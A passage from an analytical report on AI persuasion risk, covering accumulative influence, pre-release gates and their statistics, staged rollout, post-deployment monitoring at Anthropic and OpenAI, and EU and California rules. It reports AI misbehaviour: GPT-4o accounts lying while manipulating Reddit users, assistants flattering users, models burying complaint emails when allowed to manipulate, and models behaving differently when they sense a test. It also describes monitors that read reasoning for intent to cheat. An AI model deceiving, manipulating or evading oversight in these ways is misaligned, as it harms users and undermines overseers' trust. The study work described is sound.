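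Tadepalli's other evidence comes from covert campaigns. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five, none of which had found a real audience. He also mentions hundreds of fake social media accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He offers no measurement, but his explanation for why persuasion works better in studies is plausible. Study participants volunteer their attention for a long conversation, probably don't hold the belief very strongly, and trust the AI by default, whereas a canvasser has only moments to get someone's attention. He calls the study setting "easy-mode persuasion".

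Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView that used GPT-4o to argue with members, who hadn't signed up for a study. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that the accounts outperformed about 98% of ordinary users at changing people's minds. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI paid people to rate its arguments on similar subjects. The accounts also lied freely, posing as a rape victim in one case and a trauma counsellor in another. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

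Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the deceit makes the result more realistic, because anyone using AI to do serious harm would lie too. The experiment shows that an AI can persuade people outside the lab once it has a willing audience. But members of this forum post their opinions to have them challenged, so the accounts did not face the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli consider decisive.

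Even so, Linch places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, well below what the experiments alone suggest, because its real-world reach and visible effects seem so modest. This estimate defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. On that definition, getting people to listen is partly a skill that AI could improve. If Simon is right about the foreseeable future, AI will get better at this slowly or people will learn to ignore it.

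### The assistants people already consult

Getting people's attention is hardest for strangers who send them messages. A company that runs a popular assistant already has its users' attention, because they open the app and ask questions. The argument about accumulative harm mainly concerns these assistants, so low response rates to campaign texts are weak evidence against it. The relevant figure is how many people ask an assistant about subjects on which it could influence them.

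*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from the Reuters Institute, calls people who use chatbots for news a "small but growing share of the public". The institute's *Digital News Report* for 2026, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, according to the University of Oxford. The Decoder reported that these users' most common use was asking follow-up questions, at 42%, so many of them are having some kind of conversation and not just reading headlines.

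People who use chatbots for news differ from the typical citizen. The Decoder reports that 17% of people aged 18 to 24 used them for news, compared with 5% of the oldest group. About 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right did so. Among self-described news lovers the share was 18%, compared with 7% of casual readers. Keen followers of politics may be hard to persuade because they already have firm opinions, but young people may be easier. These figures also leave out other occasions for influence, such as when people ask an assistant about a vaccine, a divorce or a quarrel with a friend.

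Political campaigns already act as if chatbots influence voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, which the liberal-leaning group Run for Something built to help candidates track what chatbots tell voters about them. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognise the election he was running in. He got profiles for himself and his opponents onto Ballotpedia, an election website that chatbots draw on. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates also need to appear on Wikipedia and Reddit. A candidate who reaches voters this way pays nothing per conversation, because the voter starts it.

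Repeated use also changes the worked example. Suppose a fifth of the people who use chatbots for news, or 2% of the population, discuss the same contested issue with an assistant every week. The assistant isn't trying to persuade them, so each conversation moves them by only half a point. With a weekly persistence of 0.9, the repetition formula gives a shift that settles at 5 points among these users, or 0.1 point across the population. That is more than twice what remained after one strongly persuasive conversation, and it lasts as long as the weekly conversations continue. The calculation assumes that the same people return to the same subject every week and that the assistant always favours the same side, and few people may use an assistant that way.

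### Whether the assistants lean

The calculation also depends on whether popular assistants favour the same side when nobody tells them to, since opposite leans would cancel out.

Experiments in which models are told to persuade can't settle this, though they offer a hint that models are more persuasive when arguing for the Democratic side. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found larger effects when models argued for a policy, the Democratic position, than when they argued against it. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, as CBS News reports, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points when the conversation was about policy, while one supporting Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points. In both cases the researchers chose which side the model argued. The benchmark's result may not be about party, because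 the Democratic side always defended a proposal, and proposals may be easier to defend than to attack.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, models shifted opinions without being instructed to persuade, so an assistant with a political lean would probably influence its users. But the paper doesn't show that the leading assistants share a lean. They could lean left on one issue and right on another, or change direction with an update. If one party does more work on the websites that assistants draw on, the assistants' answers may also come to favour its candidates without any developer intending it.

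### What would count as evidence

*Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Daily Maverick, 2026) argues that these conversations are especially troubling because they are private. Governments seldom police the content of political ads, so the public relies on journalists and general outrage to expose bad ones, and neither can respond to a conversation that only one person sees. Outsiders usually can't inspect these conversations, but the article overstates the problem when it claims that nobody monitors them, since OpenAI investigates misuse and Parsi's campaign received every exchange its chatbot had with voters.

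This limits what Tadepalli's search can establish. He examined spending, polls and public posts, where an organised campaign would leave traces. A slight lean in millions of private answers would leave no such traces, and users might not notice it themselves. No one has compared a population that uses assistants with an otherwise similar one that doesn't. This is difficult because users differ from other people in age and politics, as the news figures show, so a simple comparison would mix up the assistant's effects with existing differences.

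A lack of evidence doesn't support the critics' position either. If they treat every election without visible AI influence as a sign that the influence is well hidden, no evidence could ever count against their claim. They should say how large an effect they expect, on which opinions and among which users.

Researchers could test the worked example's prediction about weekly use. The shift of 0.1 point across a population would be almost impossible to detect, but a 5-point shift among regular users would be detectable. Researchers could recruit people who already discuss politics with an assistant and randomly give half of them a version adjusted to remove any lean. After six months, with about 520 people in each group and opinions spread evenly over the scale, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If they found one, sceptics could no longer say that AI persuades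 only people who are paid to listen. If a larger trial ruled out even a 1-point difference on the subjects that critics worry about most, it would seriously weaken the political version of the accumulation argument, though rare and severe harms to a few users would need a separate test.

The sceptics' claim about campaigns is easier to check. A campaign could text a random half of its list and later survey both halves, including people who didn't reply to the texts. A lasting difference of half a point would be far larger than the West Virginia response rates suggest is possible, and Simon and Tadepalli would have to explain it.

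## Is a pre-deployment capability gate the wrong tool?

Both of these trials need a system that people already use. A developer has to decide whether to release a new model before then, based on a few weeks of testing. If critics of capability thresholds are right, such testing reveals little about accumulative harm. Concluding that developers shouldn't gate persuasion at all would require a separate argument.

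### What a test of the model leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that people can rarely judge safety by looking at a model alone. A phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open an attachment. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, a propagandist could ask a model that makes only true statements to summarise real news stories, and then add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where people use a model's output, for example in email scanners.

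Their essay is mainly about misuse, in which someone hides their purpose from the model. Its conclusion also applies to accumulative harm, but for a different reason. Accumulative harm doesn't require such a person, and the missing facts don't exist yet when the model is tested. Nobody knows at that point how many people will use the model in a year, what instructions and features its products will have, or what rival assistants will be telling the same people.

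Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception in their essay for harms such as people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, where they say studying models does make sense. They mention an investigation in which most models often answered questions about an election incorrectly. An assistant that gives millions of people slightly slanted answers is more like this case than like phishing. A tester can find the slant before any user reads the answers, even without knowing how much damage it will do.

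Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the conditions of deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. This seems right for persuasion. Training can make a model flatter people less, but it can't limit how many people use the model.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) supports setting limits in advance for weapons, cyberattacks and several other dangers, but says that misinformation may not call for stalling development or deployment as those dangers would. The paper uses "misinformation" to mean false content that nobody intends as a deception. Such content comes from basic abilities that a model uses for everything, and the risk depends largely on context. The same errors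 could be harmless in a tool for writing fiction and dangerous in one that helps with legal work. The paper still proposes a threshold for misinformation, but it covers only false outputs that cause "immediate severe harms", so most accumulative harm would fall outside it.

Giving each model a single score also assumes that a model which manipulates people in one setting will tend to do so in others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested this by running six models through 13,590 simulated scenarios. In some, the model was a seller answering a buyer's factual questions about a product that might have known defects. In others, it argued for a false claim in front of three AI jurors. The paper ranked the models by manipulativeness in each of five settings. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time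 and 0 no relationship. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

With only six models, each of these correlations is very imprecise, and no people took part, so the study doesn't rule out a general tendency to manipulate. But a developer who tests a model in one setting shouldn't assume the result holds in others. Akbulut and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their studies with people, and they recommend testing a model in the high-risk subjects people will probably use it for.

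### How many people a test would need

Suppose a developer tests the right product on the right subject. It randomly assigns some people to talk to the new model and others to have no persuasive conversation, then compares the groups' average opinions on a 0 to 100 scale. Opinions vary, so the averages would differ a little by chance even if the model had no effect. The typical size of this chance difference is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of people's opinions and n is the number of people in each group.

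Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. To meet both standards, the true effect, δ, has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance difference. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

Since δ is squared, an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people to detect. If σ is 25 points, the numbers are:

| True effect (points) | People needed in each group |
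|---|---|
| 30 | about 11 |
| 5 | about 390 |
| 1 | about 9,800 |
| 0.1 | about 980,000 |

The six-month trial of regular users needed 520 people per group, rather than 390, to detect a 5-point difference, because evenly spread opinions have a standard deviation of about 29.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, which averaged about 1,120 people in three groups. By this formula, a study of that size could detect a difference of about 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 participants, enough to detect a difference of about half a point if split into two equal groups. Neither study size was large enough to detect an effect of 0.1 point, which weekly use might multiply tenfold or more.

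Developers would need fewer people if they also asked for opinions before the conversation, because this removes much of the variation between people. If the two ratings correlate at 0.9, the number needed falls by about four-fifths. Detecting an effect of 0.1 point would still take about 190,000 people in each group, and Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users when Chen and colleagues recruited there. A test of repeated use would also have to keep all these people for months.

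Rare harms are also hard to detect. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a developer would have to observe about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of seeing one case. That case would be weak evidence that the model caused the harm, because people also have breakdowns without chatbots. If one person in 10,000 would have had a breakdown anyway and the model doubles the risk, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase reliably.

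Tests can be too small to confirm or rule out even large effects. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, examined Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found that the model was more inclined to manipulate than earlier ones but "did not see evidence that this increase translates into greater manipulative efficacy". In the same report, the estimated odds of a participant switching sides were more than twice as high as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margin of error was too wide to establish a difference. Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro persuades better. The data are too thin to give much confidence in that explanation or to be reassuring.

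If a developer may release a model unless a test finds a problem, a small test makes release more likely. A stricter gate would require the developer to show that the whole margin of error around the model's result is below the threshold. This would be practical for a threshold of 20 points, but not 0.1 point.

### What a gate can still catch

By the same arithmetic, a gate is more useful when the effect is very large. A model that moved people by 30 points, more than twice the effect of the AI that beat champion debaters, would stand out in a test with a few dozen participants. Nobody has shown that such a model is possible, but a developer can easily check for one, especially if it already runs persuasion studies.

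If such a model appeared, monitoring might be too slow. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery about three days after the rollout began. An extreme persuader could change many minds in that time, and Mowshowitz worries that the people it had persuaded would then oppose withdrawing it. Some harms could come from persuading just one person in a position of great responsibility.

Gates matter most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restore the previous version, as OpenAI did, but nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them. Raman and colleagues note that developers can't monitor or shut down a model after publishing its weights, and they advise leaving a margin of safety below the level that would count as severe. They were discussing weapons, but the reasoning also applies to persuasion, especially because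 Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about 50% more persuasive by having another model select its replies.

A gate also gives someone a chance to refuse to release the model before users depend on it. A delay at that point costs the company money. Six months after launch, anyone who wants the model withdrawn has to argue against customers who have built products on it and some users who have grown attached to it. A gate can provide this advantage even if its test isn't very precise, as long as someone is willing to refuse the release.

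The main danger of keeping a gate is that people may read too much into a pass. Google, for instance, considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of its critical levels. For persuasion, a pass would show only that the model isn't an extreme persuader, which would be little help in predicting its effect on a billion users.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another use for the same kind of testing. They think testers should find out what the newest models allow an adversary to do, rather than ask whether anyone could misuse a model, since the answer to that is always yes. For disinformation, that would mean trying to build a bot that can sustain a persuasive political conversation over a long period. The results would serve as a warning to people who build defences elsewhere, such as detection of bot accounts on social media.

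They would also have outsiders lead the testing. A developer that finds a danger it can't fix would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous model, so it has a reason not to look very hard. A developer that runs a gate entirely by itself has the same reason.

### Insufficient, badly aimed or useless?

The case against gating can support any of three conclusions, which are easy to confuse. The mildest is that gates are insufficient, because a model can pass one and still do serious harm. This follows from the argument about accumulation if its premises hold. Even a perfect measurement of peak persuasiveness wouldn't account for the number of users, and a developer can't measure a 0.1-point effect before release at any reasonable cost.

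Whether a gate on peak capability measures the right thing depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. It measures how persuasive a model can be when someone tells it to persuade, which is the right test for an extreme persuader. It is the wrong test for accumulative harm, which may come from what an assistant does by default to people who only wanted help with something else.

The argument about accumulation doesn't show that gates are useless, because it doesn't establish that extreme persuasion is impossible, that tests would miss it, or that developers could always notice and undo the damage in time. Narayanan and Kapoor don't draw that conclusion, and they say explicitly that they don't think testing or aligning models is useless.

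So the argument supports adding other measures and moving some of the gates, but not abolishing them. OpenAI could defend having no persuasion threshold by saying that extreme persuaders are too speculative to plan for. But the fact that most harm from persuasion is gradual doesn't justify that decision, because there could still be a small chance of sudden harm.

### Gates on behaviour

A developer could refuse to release a model because of what it is willing to do, regardless of how well it does it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which could test for this willingness. It has 600 topics in six categories, ranging from harmless facts and opinions through conspiracy theories to plainly harmful acts such as mass murder. The model is instructed to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who starts out disagreeing. An AI judge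 then decides whether each of the model's replies is an attempt to persuade.

Because the test involves no human participants, it can cover subjects on which persuading anyone would be unethical, and a run through a company's API takes about ten minutes. On a sample of replies that researchers labelled by hand, the judge's verdict matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. The judge could usually detect an attempt to persuade, but it did no better than chance at rating the strength of attempts on a 100-step scale.

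Ordinary safety tests can miss models that will try to persuade people to commit harmful acts. In this test, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with such acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 of 100 cases.

In the February 2026 retest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on almost all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate also depended on how much it was set to reason before answering, at about 90% on the low setting and about 25% on the high one. The rate had risen and fallen across successive versions of Gemini Pro with no clear trend.

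These results make a good case for a gate. Two companies got the rate close to zero, so the fault can be fixed, and a ten-minute test would have shown Google the problem. But a developer would need to run the test on every version and at every setting, and a pass wouldn't cover models that other people have altered. When Kowal and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training designed to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused.

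The test does much less about accumulative harm. It measures whether a model obeys an explicit instruction to persuade, so an assistant that flattered everyone or leaned slightly towards one party could pass easily. The retested GPT and Claude models still refused only 15% to 20% of the time when the topic was conspiracy theories or undermining human control of AI.

A developer could, however, adapt the method by simulating ordinary conversations and counting how often its assistant endorses a bad idea, favours one party or pleads with a user who wants to leave. This avoids much of the sample-size problem, because the developer is sampling replies instead of people. The developer would still need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000, but a computer can generate those without putting anyone at risk.

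In one test by Zaman and colleagues, an assistant sorted 20 emails for a product manager, while a hidden instruction told it that messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Claude almost never buried those messages, even with explicit permission to manipulate. With the same permission, four of the other five models misdirected them more often than other messages, by more than 25 percentage points. An assistant that hides complaints can change what its user believes without making any argument, and a persuasion score would not reveal this.

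Behavioural tests have two weaknesses. First, simulated users don't behave like real ones, and Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than with real people. Second, using these tactics more often didn't reliably make Gemini more persuasive, so a developer could count flattering replies without knowing how many people they will harm.

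Akbulut and colleagues believe manipulation is wrong even when it fails. If so, a developer needs no proof of further harm before limiting it. This reasoning is easy to apply to guilt-tripping, which few people would defend, but harder to apply to warmth or political lean, where someone has to decide how much is too much.

### Gates on products

Another possibility is to approve particular uses of a model. Raman and colleagues recommend barring a model from sensitive applications when its results are highly uncertain and the estimated risk is high. The same error rate might be acceptable in advice about house plants but unacceptable in healthcare. They mention 95% reliability with 95% confidence as a common healthcare standard. For persuasion, a company might release a model for coding at once but hold back a companion app for teenagers until it had tested what the app says when users try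 to leave. This test would cover the app's instructions, memory and advertising as well as the model.

This is harder to do for a general assistant, because the same person may ask it about a house plant and a lump in his neck. The company would have to set limits by subject, with stricter ones for medicine or elections than for gardening. Products also change after approval, so approval would have to lapse whenever a company made a significant change. Sabour and colleagues turned a helpful GPT-4o assistant into a manipulative one by changing only its instructions.

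Growth in users could count as a significant change. Raman and colleagues note that EU law imposes additional rules on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. A similar rule for assistants could require a new review at 10 million users and another at 100 million, even if the model stayed the same. This would address the complaint that capability thresholds ignore exposure, though each review would only be as good as the evidence the company had gathered by then. The reviews also wouldn't show the combined effect of several companies' assistants unless someone reviewed them together.

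Other companies own many of the products built on a model, and the model's developer may know little about them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A product gate could place its duties on the companies that own the products, since they choose the model's instructions and the audience.

### Widening access in stages

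A developer could also release a model to 30,000 people, then to a million, then to everyone. If the model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, the first stage would harm about three people and the second about 100, compared with 90,000 if the developer released it to all 900 million users at once. Larger stages would also make average effects easier to measure. If a million users answered a survey, half with the new model and half with the old one, the developer could detect a difference of about 0.14 point.

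The developer should choose these people at random, because volunteers who enjoy trying new technology may be more or less vulnerable than the people who arrive later. The developer also needs to decide beforehand what result would stop the release. OpenAI's small trial of its April 2025 update measured whether people liked the update, so adding stages with the same measure might only have recorded more approval.

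Slow effects are a harder problem. If a user has one conversation a week and weekly persistence is 0.9, the repetition formula gives only about a fifth of the eventual shift after two conversations, and nine-tenths after about 22 weeks. A two-week stage would therefore miss most of the effect, while a 22-week stage would delay the full release by five months, during which rivals might release several models of their own. A company unwilling to wait that long could release the model to everyone and keep measuring, but it would then depend on its monitoring to notice the harm.

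## What can existing monitoring detect?

Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic measurement of how people use a released system and how it affects them. Companies are well placed to measure use because they hold records of millions of conversations and don't have to recruit participants. Effects are harder to measure because these records don't show what people went on to believe.

### What Anthropic found in 1.5 million conversations

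*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, were looking for what they call disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. This is broader than manipulation because it includes people who hand Claude a decision without being encouraged to.

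To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from ratings and summaries of similar cases. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for three kinds of potential harm:

- Distorted beliefs: severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.
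- Distorted value judgements: severe if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude.
- Distorted actions: severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

Severely distorted beliefs were the most common kind of severe case, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of software conversations, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

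Claude most often distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought, and seldom by inventing things. In one group of conversations, users took coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". A persuasion test would probably miss this, because such tests usually have the model argue against the participant's opinion.

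Monitoring on this scale largely solves the sample-size problem for rare behaviour. At a rate of 0.076%, a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations contains about 1,140 severe cases. If the cases are independent, Anthropic would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 12% between one such week and another, which no affordable trial before release could do.

The calculation assumes that the ratings are consistent. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still score well. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

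A slight political lean would be harder to find with this method. Opus could give a moderate rating to a reply containing biased information, but it rated each conversation separately, and a reply that leaves out one good argument can look reasonable on its own. Finding the lean would require comparing many replies on the same issue.

### Why a transcript shows potential harm

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether her boyfriend's slow replies mean he is losing interest, and Claude tells her confidently that they do. She might believe Claude, dismiss the answer, or have already made up her mind. The transcript is the same in all three cases unless she says which one is true.

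Sharma and colleagues report mainly the potential for harm. They compare it to that of a doctor, who controls access to medicines and shapes how a patient understands an illness, which could lead to harm but often doesn't. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% (about 270), they found signs of a distorted action. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

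The researchers think the true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude about it. But some of these users might have held the same belief and done the same thing without Claude, and the study had no comparison group to test this. The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately and didn't follow users from week to week, so the study doesn't provide the numbers required for the repetition formula.

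### A rising rate that nobody could explain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually for several months, so the releases alone can't explain it. People were also discussing risky subjects more often, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample. The researchers could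 not tell which explanation was right. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the older model, it could have compared them with the other users.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, even when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had taken an action they regretted. Feedback buttons can therefore help identify advice that backfired, but users will tend to rate comforting falsehoods positively. OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it trained GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up ratings.

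Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like and helps score a model's answers during post-training. On 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, choosing the answers the preference model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common, so ordinary training can't be relied on to reduce them.

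Anthropic published these results, and the researchers released their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis. They say they want to raise awareness and inform the design of assistants. These aims leave open what rate, if any, would lead Anthropic to change or withdraw a model.

### OpenAI's counts of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of trouble in their conversations. OpenAI wrote detailed guides for identifying these conversations, had outside clinicians review the guides, and used them to measure how often the conversations occur. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, a common estimate for late 2025.

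| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs. OpenAI describes the figures as initial estimates and warns that small differences in method can change them substantially.

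Suppose the true rate of psychosis or mania is 0.07%, and a detector catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would find 630 of the 700 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI would then report a rate of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate. If engineers later halved the false alarms, the reported rate would fall by about 30% without any change in users' health. OpenAI acknowledges that future figures may not be directly comparable with past ones, which makes the figures much less useful as a warning.

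The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people will have had these symptoms before they used it, and OpenAI points out that such distress exists in every society. The attachment figure comes closer to measuring an effect of the product, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it, though a lonely person might have become attached to something else.

OpenAI responded to these findings by retraining the default model, and estimated that replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% to 80% less common in these kinds of conversation. Clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Monitoring after release also changed testing before release, as OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard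 safety tests for future models. OpenAI measured success by whether ChatGPT replied as it wanted, and nobody reported whether the users got better.

A company can also survey its users. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, researchers from OpenAI and MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, alongside the month-long trial with 981 people. OpenAI had never studied attachment to ChatGPT before. A survey can reveal loneliness that a user never mentions to the chatbot, but a single survey can't show whether heavy use caused it.

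In a later update, OpenAI described "safety summaries" as part of its work on risks that become clear only over time, from signs spread across many messages. This comes closer to addressing accumulated harm than rating each message separately does. So far it covers only self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI has also been introducing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, and alerts to a contact the user chooses, in addition to the alerts parents can receive about their teenagers. Unlike statistics, these alerts reach someone who can check on the person, but they are sent only when a crisis is serious enough to justify one.

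### What OpenAI watches for in 2026

In its November 2026 account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI says it monitors its most capable models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. The monitors check a model's reasoning and actions for mistakes or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes the cheating easier to catch. The Safety Advisory Group and the board committee that oversee releases may also review decisions about these protections.

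Monitoring an assistant's reasoning could catch a plan to deceive a user if the assistant stated the plan there. It would be less likely to detect an assistant that flattered people or favoured one party out of habit, because there might be no plan to find. OpenAI's reports on covert influence operations do not cover such habits either, since they track malicious accounts rather than effects on ordinary users.

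OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives a further reason to study models in actual use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since a model might be expected to behave better when it knows it is being tested. The tests still helped rank models, because those that did better in tests also tended to do better in use. Some of OpenAI's tests check whether a model follows the Model Spec, which now includes respect for human agency, so the company could also count apparent violations in ordinary conversations.

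Outsiders have begun to see more of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

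Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but not findings that are merely unfavourable, which is a useful protection. However, OpenAI says the first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they will provide little evidence of how ChatGPT affects the public.

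### What European law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires its signatories to assess the same four systemic risks that OpenAI lists in its Frontier Governance Framework. It describes harmful manipulation as strategic distortion through persuasion, deception or personal targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Including large populations means the definition considers reach, which OpenAI's and Google's thresholds mostly leave out. But the word "strategic" narrows the definition, because it fits a propaganda campaign much better than an assistant whose training unintentionally made it agreeable.

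Signatories must also monitor a model after release, to check whether its risks are still acceptable and whether their report on it needs updating. The Code suggests sources such as user feedback and privacy-protecting analysis of usage records. A company could satisfy much of this with a study like Anthropic's, but would have the same difficulty showing what changed users' minds. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

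The Code is voluntary. A developer can sign it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the law behind it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI notes that its Frontier Governance Framework depends on legal thresholds of computing power. A small model with a vast number of users could therefore fall outside the framework.

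The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. Under Article 34, a designated service must assess its systemic risks at least once a year and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include foreseeable harm to elections, public debate, public health and people's mental well-being. The duty covers harm that builds up gradually across many incidents, even if no model reaches a capability threshold, so this rule fits accumulative harm best of those discussed here.

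Article 37 requires companies to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 40 gives regulators access to data and lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. Researchers might ask for the results of a company's own A/B tests, which would be far more informative about cause and effect than transcripts. But a company that has never measured its users' opinions has no such results to share.

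These duties apply to ChatGPT only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over the limit, but in late 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it. The figure covers only search, so a designation based on it might leave out conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Those could include many personal conversations, the kind in which Anthropic found the highest rates of potential harm.

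### What California's laws count

California's companion chatbot law (Senate Bill 243), signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Their operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services.

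This number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are suicidal, if the chatbot gets better at recognising them, or if the company grows. Dividing it by the number of users would correct only for growth. The required report also doesn't cover persuasion or attachment, so an app could use guilt to stop people from leaving, as several did in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, without affecting its figures.

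California's separate law on frontier AI requires developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Vague commitments are difficult to violate, and OpenAI's framework for this law has no levels for harmful manipulation, so monitoring could not show that the company had exceeded one.

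### Whether anything found after release triggers action

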